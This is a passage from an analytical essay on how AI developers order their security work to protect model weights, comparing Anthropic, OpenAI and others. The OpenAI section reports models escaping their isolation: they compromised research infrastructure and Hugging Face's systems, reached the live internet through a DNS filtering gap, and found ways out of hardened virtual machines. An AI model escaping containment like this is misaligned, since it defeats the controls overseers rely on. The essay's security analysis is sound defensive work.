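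The first warning came in 1980, and investigators confirmed it in 1982 and 1983, but construction continued until August 1985. The United States then had several options. Hyde gives the estimates made at the time, though he considered them unreliable.

| Option | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Replace the top three floors | $202 million |
| Replace the top five floors | $225 million |
| Tear down the building and rebuild it on the same foundation | $270 million |
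| Finish the building for other uses and add a secure annex | $320–350 million |

The government eventually chose a partial rebuild. According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*, workers took the eight-story building down to the sixth-floor slab and added four new floors and a penthouse. The secure area is above the fifth floor. Congress provided $240 million. The physical work took 40 months, from the start of demolition in January 1997 until the building was ready in May 2000. Construction had halted more than 11 years before demolition began, and most of that time went to studies, negotiations and disputes in Congress.

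The embassy case supports the claim that some faults in a building can't be repaired in place. It is weaker evidence that a new building is always better, since the partial rebuild was the cheapest option on the list. The embassy's builders had also worked for the adversary. An ordinary data center's lack of shielding is a smaller problem than microphones hidden in the concrete, although some of its equipment may come from suppliers in a rival country.

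Diplomats stayed in the old embassy, which the government spent $35 million renovating as a temporary fix. When the project ran over budget, the government cut the counterintelligence work, which included secure meeting rooms. Hyde doubted that secure rooms were enough anyway, because people can't keep every sensitive remark inside them. AI developers have the same problem with algorithmic secrets, which researchers discuss all day. Weights are easier to confine because they are files that stay on the server where engineers put them, so a few secure rooms in an old building can protect weights better than algorithmic secrets.

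### Starting with a small site

Nevo's proposed program combines the two approaches. It would start with a feasibility study, followed by a pilot and then full construction. The study would assess whether any existing government or commercial buildings are worth retrofitting. It would also work out the construction requirements, the legal powers needed and how to run the site.

The pilot would not train large models from scratch, so it could be much smaller than a training cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips. Its smaller size makes using an existing building more plausible. Engineers could test security equipment there, and staff could learn the procedures before the main site opened. The government would own the full-scale sites and run them with private partners, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

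A developer could follow the same plan on its own, with a single weight enclave in a suitable building. This would protect its best finished model years before a full cluster was ready. The developer would also learn how much the rules slow people down while it could still change the design of the larger site. But an enclave that only runs models can't show whether large-scale training works with signed code. The developer would have to test that separately, perhaps by training a small model in the enclave.

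### Which work belongs where

A developer should decide whether to build each part new or retrofit it mainly by how much depends on that part and whether it will move to the new site.

| Part | Where to do the work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, shielding and protected cable ducts | New site | Builders would have to open finished structures |
| Chips with SL5 features | New cluster | Nobody can add circuits to a finished chip |
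| Research network and large weight enclaves | New cluster | An empty network has no forgotten copies or connections |
| First small enclave for running models | Existing building, if one is suitable | It needs little space and can open sooner |
| Access limits and a search for stray copies | Existing environment | Today's weights are there |
| Vetting, need-to-know rules and working habits | Existing environment | The same people will use the new site |
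| Software | Existing environment first, with new checks on entry | Engineers can improve it while they wait for the building |

Offices fall between building new and retrofitting, because a re-accredited SCIF or prefabricated rooms may be enough for researchers even if the developer needs a new data hall.

Engineers can do most of the security work on people and software at any time, but they can add shielding to a new building only while its design is open. A developer that is about to approve a data center therefore has to decide on the structure first, even if its present network has more urgent faults. Limiting access a week later does little harm, whereas missing the building cycle delays the shielding by two years.

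The developer also needs to set a date for ending protected work in the old environment. On that date it has to delete the weights there, including backups, and cancel the accounts that could reach them. If it keeps the old cluster as a fallback for protected models, it has to defend both sites, and an attacker can choose the weaker one.

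## What order have AI developers followed so far?

Leading developers have worked mainly on the systems they already use. Anthropic and OpenAI both began with access rules and network connections, often after an incident or a worrying test result. Their public plans for isolated networks and secure data centers came later and are much vaguer. Both companies keep some of their security plans secret, so either may have ordered buildings or chips without announcing it.

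### Anthropic's goals and dates

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment in its safety policy to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Firstpost quotes co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that a company might be unable to reach the highest security levels alone, citing RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

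Without the commitment to pause, Anthropic's main security deadlines are the ones it sets itself. Anthropic publishes them in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, partly because it hopes public dates will make its departments work together. It removes some details that could help attackers from the public version and shares the full version with its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

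| Security goal | Target date | Progress by October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin long-term research projects | April 1, 2026 | Two projects under way, announced April 2 |
| List what an extremely secure research environment needs, with rough costs and timelines | May 15, later September 30, 2026 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Achieved |
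| Keep central records of important AI development and have AI search them for threats | January 1, 2027 | Still open |
| Complete most items on a long list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Still open, with data-center security newly added |

For its long-term projects, Anthropic considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development. It chose two other projects instead, according to *Previous goals*, its archive of earlier versions of the roadmap. One was a small mock research environment with isolated networks, a few controlled remote connections and matching physical security. Anthropic wanted to find out how much these restrictions would slow its researchers down.

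The other project checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This would expose an attacker who had secretly altered or replaced the model, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the weights. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all the text its models send within the company. The signatures have revealed one rare, harmless error.

In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of the mock environment by four and a half months so that staff could work on the general list of improvements, which it expected to benefit safety more. Early discussions had also made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

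This is a real case of quick work displacing slow work. In the 47-month schedule described earlier, postponing the inventory by four and a half months would delay the secure cluster by the same amount. Anthropic's choice is still defensible, because if powerful AI arrives before an isolated network can be ready, only improvements to the existing systems will protect the first such models. But a company that repeats this reasoning every year will never start building the network, which would protect later models.

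By October Anthropic had become somewhat more positive about isolation. It had built prototype environments, run real work in them to measure the lost productivity, and looked at which systems would take longest to change. It had begun adding some of the necessary controls to its ordinary systems, and it planned to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". Training and research are harder to isolate because they need much more flexibility.

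Physical security came last. The mock environment was supposed to include it, but Anthropic put that effort into other work. In October, Anthropic added physical security at data centers to its July 2027 goal because it is building more of its own data centers. If the previous section's argument is right, this is the last good moment to add it. However, the goal may cover only fences, guards and cameras, and Anthropic has not promised to meet SL5's building rules.

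The July date is also late by Anthropic's own forecast. The company considers it plausible that AI could fully automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but the broad security goal is due months later. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic warning investors that it "may imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

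### What fits into six weeks?

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons were to improve "the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) also reports that no incident prompted the delay. More than 100 technical employees moved from advancing the models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

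Anthropic's similar effort in the spring gives some idea of what six weeks can achieve. In early April its security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer, after roughly two or three months.

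In that time Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights. It set its computing clusters to block unapproved outbound traffic and made internal services verify one another's identity before communicating. It also retired old configurations and shared services that attackers might have used.

Six weeks is about half as long, so it is enough for part of such a program. Engineers could cut access to the storage meant for the new model, close unneeded connections and test the result with simulated attacks. The vetting team in the earlier example would start about 35 cases in that time and finish none. Six weeks is also far too short to complete a building or a chip, since it is 3 percent of the 47-month schedule.

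The security team has longer than six weeks before the new weights become valuable, because a model is worth little when pretraining begins and a large run can last for months. Anthropic can therefore keep improving its defenses during training, as long as the work doesn't interrupt the run. The extra time may be enough to vet the few people who can copy the weights.

The six-week delay will barely change when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so most progress toward the next models does too. The six weeks help developers guard one model but hardly change when they need the rest of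 their security work to be ready.

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project expects that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days as a starting point. That would delay full automation by about two months and make every project's latest start date two months later, which helps a little with a project that takes four years.

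Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay sets Anthropic back. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether it might have planned to spend these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### OpenAI's pauses and its offline training

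OpenAI seems to have given early attention to algorithmic secrets. Dataconomy, citing a 2025 report in the *Financial Times*, describes a policy of "information tenting", which limits who may know about sensitive methods and new products. While OpenAI was developing its reasoning model o1, only cleared members of the project could discuss it in shared offices. The company also moved some of its technology to offline computers, put fingerprint scanners on certain rooms and blocked internet connections by default.

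These measures protect secrets that someone could reveal in a sentence, so they fit the argument for guarding secrets first. They may have kept useful details of o1 inside OpenAI, but DeepSeek still released a similar model within months.

OpenAI made its largest known changes to its research systems in 2026, after its own models got around the controls isolating them in an internal cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the incident, in which the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

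OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work before allowing that work to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports stronger isolation for code that models write, fewer permanent privileges and the removal of shared services that attackers might exploit. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold.

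OpenAI did this work in an explicit order. It applied the strictest rules to its most capable models and to cybersecurity work, and moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. A significant number of other projects were still waiting in mid-August. The company wrote that the changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models.

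On September 20 another model reached the live internet. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety argument had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. In August OpenAI had described controls under which no single compromise should be enough to give a model internet access. It was still moving work to them, so this run may not have had all of them.

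OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system again. On October 23 OpenAI announced that it had resumed training. Under the new arrangements, frontier training has no live internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate.

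OpenAI made these changes to stop models from escaping, but they also help prevent weight theft. A thief who controls a training machine needs an outbound connection, just as an escaping model does. The changes cover much less than SL5 would, because they protect the training environment but not the researchers' terminals or the building.

OpenAI's experience is some evidence that isolation doesn't have to wait for a new site. A developer can cut off training jobs in an existing cluster from the internet within weeks or months, if it accepts interruptions to research. It can then find out which jobs need outside data.

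### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have published less about what they have done, so their safety policies are the main evidence.

Google DeepMind matches its security targets to what a model can do. For misuse risks, the target in its 2026 policy is SL2 with additions. The 2025 version recommended protection in line with SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any team of Google's AI researchers. That is a higher target than most companies have published, but it was a recommendation with no completion date.

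Under Meta's 2025 framework, only a core research team would have access to a high-risk model. If a model posed critical risks, Meta would stop development and protect the weights as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition gives Meta wide discretion, because slow security measures are the most likely to fail it.

In its 2025 risk policy, xAI set a standard of preventing motivated non-state attackers from stealing its model. This corresponds roughly to SL3 or below. The standard doesn't cover the attackers who would make shielded buildings necessary.

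Most of these commitments depend on whether a model has reached a capability threshold. This is sensible for measures that take weeks, since the developer can introduce them when tests show that a model is getting close, but it doesn't work for a building. If construction takes two years and starts when a model passes the threshold in January 2028, the protection won't be in place until January 2030. The developer would need an earlier trigger for slow work, such as a forecast that a model might pass the threshold within four years.

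### Do outside standards set an order?

So far, standards mostly describe the finished protection rather than what developers should start first. RAND defines security levels but leaves each company to decide when it needs them. NIST's draft on AI data centers leaves out buildings, supply chains and staff, which account for much of the work with the longest lead times. NIST's guidance is also voluntary for private companies.

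The SL5 Task Force's draft comes closest to setting an order, because it covers only slow work and has a target date. But it doesn't schedule that work, and no developer has to follow it.

Companies have begun to propose making security a condition of further training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends that developers document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Democratic governance*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. Amodei wants the law to block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

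Such a condition gives a company a strong reason to finish security work on time. It could also encourage work with long lead times, if the company knows years ahead what it will have to prove. If regulators announced the condition only a few months in advance, companies would mostly add more quick wins, because nothing else could be ready.

### Why slow work starts late

A company that starts expensive security work pays for it now and may fall behind rivals that don't. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. A slowdown would give time for security measures, among other things.

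Competition affects slow work more than quick wins. A company that spends a week on hardware keys is better protected the following week. A company that pays for a shielded building has less to spend on chips and gets no protection from the building for years, and rivals may overtake it before the building is ready.

The company also doesn't bear all the harm from a theft. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, points out that the public may never learn of a break-in. Users and national security could then suffer while the company loses neither money nor reputation.

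Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $18 billion. A $3 billion security program would lower the chance of theft by 50 percentage points. The developer's own expected saving is

0.5 × $2 billion = $1 billion,

so the program loses it $2 billion. For society as a whole, the expected saving is

0.5 × $20 billion = $10 billion,

more than three times the cost. A developer that considers only its own losses would turn down a program that is clearly worth having.

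Two opposite beliefs about timing lead developers to put off the slow work. Some managers may think powerful AI is too far off to need a special building yet, while some developers, like Anthropic in May, doubt that isolation can be ready before powerful AI arrives.

Incidents can reduce this reluctance, as they did at OpenAI. But after an incident, a company wants to fix the fault and resume work, so it chooses measures it can finish quickly. It would not keep training paused for the four years it takes to build a new data hall.

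Amodei argues that companies can also push one another in the other direction, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then often take more interest in the practice. This probably works less well for security against spies, because a company that keeps its defenses secret can't easily show job candidates that those defenses are better than a rival's.

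Investors may be more tolerant than managers fear. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced the training delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is weak evidence, because it was a single rise less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Investors might react differently to a lasting 10 percent slowdown or a secure building that costs billions.

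Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) finds no assurance that either OpenAI or Anthropic will give itself enough time, and names market pressure as one influence. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in the same article that having "enough time" to meet reasonable standards matters more than the length of the delay. OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's spring program came close to this approach, since both ended when staff had met certain conditions. A delay with a planned end date is easier to explain to investors, but the work may not be finished by then.

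### Brundage's case against giving up

Some people in the industry put off security work because they think it is hopeless. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage uses "security doomer" for people who believe that developers can't protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He wrote the essay soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025.

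Brundage concedes much of their case. An attacker has many ways in and needs only one to work. Employees complain even about ordinary measures such as company phones. A company couldn't accept security measures that halved the speed of its research or drove its researchers to a competitor. Requiring security clearances for everyone would exclude many of the foreign researchers that American developers depend on.

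Brundage thinks it would cost too much to protect most algorithmic secrets. He would concentrate on the weights of the most capable models, because the weights are large and few people need direct access to them. He would count it as a success if stealing a model cost much more than building an equivalent one.

Brundage gives two examples of valuable things that people use and still keep safe. Nuclear weapons have to be ready at all times, yet nobody is known to have stolen one and used it. The private keys that underpin secure websites would be worth billions to a thief, but the organizations that hold them routinely protect them, even though billions of people rely on them every day.

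The examples of private keys and nuclear weapons show that strict security is compatible with some kinds of use, but they don't show that a developer can train and study a model under the same protection. A private key is tiny and can stay inside one sealed device, whereas a large model runs on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Brundage acknowledges that nuclear weapons, unlike AI models, aren't in constant use.

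His measure of success also depends on the attacker. If a model costs $1 billion to build, making theft cost $2 billion would deter a state that can build its own. A state that can't buy enough advanced chips to do so may be willing to pay the $2 billion. The defender would then have to make theft cost more than the model is worth to that state, and that could be far more than the model cost to build.

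Other skeptics question whether weights matter enough to protect. They point out that DeepSeek reproduced much of o1's ability at a reported cost of a few million dollars, and that a rival can learn from a model's answers without stealing the weights. Brundage replies that the true cost was much higher and that American developers would soon have far more expensive models. He expects that copying answers won't be enough to match some models. He also argues that even if many weights aren't worth protecting, someone should develop ways to protect the few that are.

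The most serious challenge to Brundage comes from people who accept his goal but doubt that anyone can reach it. The security specialist who answered Ryan Greenblatt knew of no measures that could reliably protect a file from the most capable states while it is in use. Brundage wrote that he had not yet seen an argument that it was impossible. Neither side can settle the question without a working system that skilled attackers have tried to break, which is one reason Brundage wants more research and pilot projects.

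Brundage's proposals also address cost. He wants governments and philanthropists to help pay for confidential computing and for free, well-documented software that lets staff use a model without being able to copy it. Once one group develops these tools, every developer can use them, so no company has to bear the whole cost while its rivals wait. The software could be ready fairly soon, but new chip features would take years. Brundage suggests that the government speed them up by offering tax credits and by considering these features when it awards contracts.
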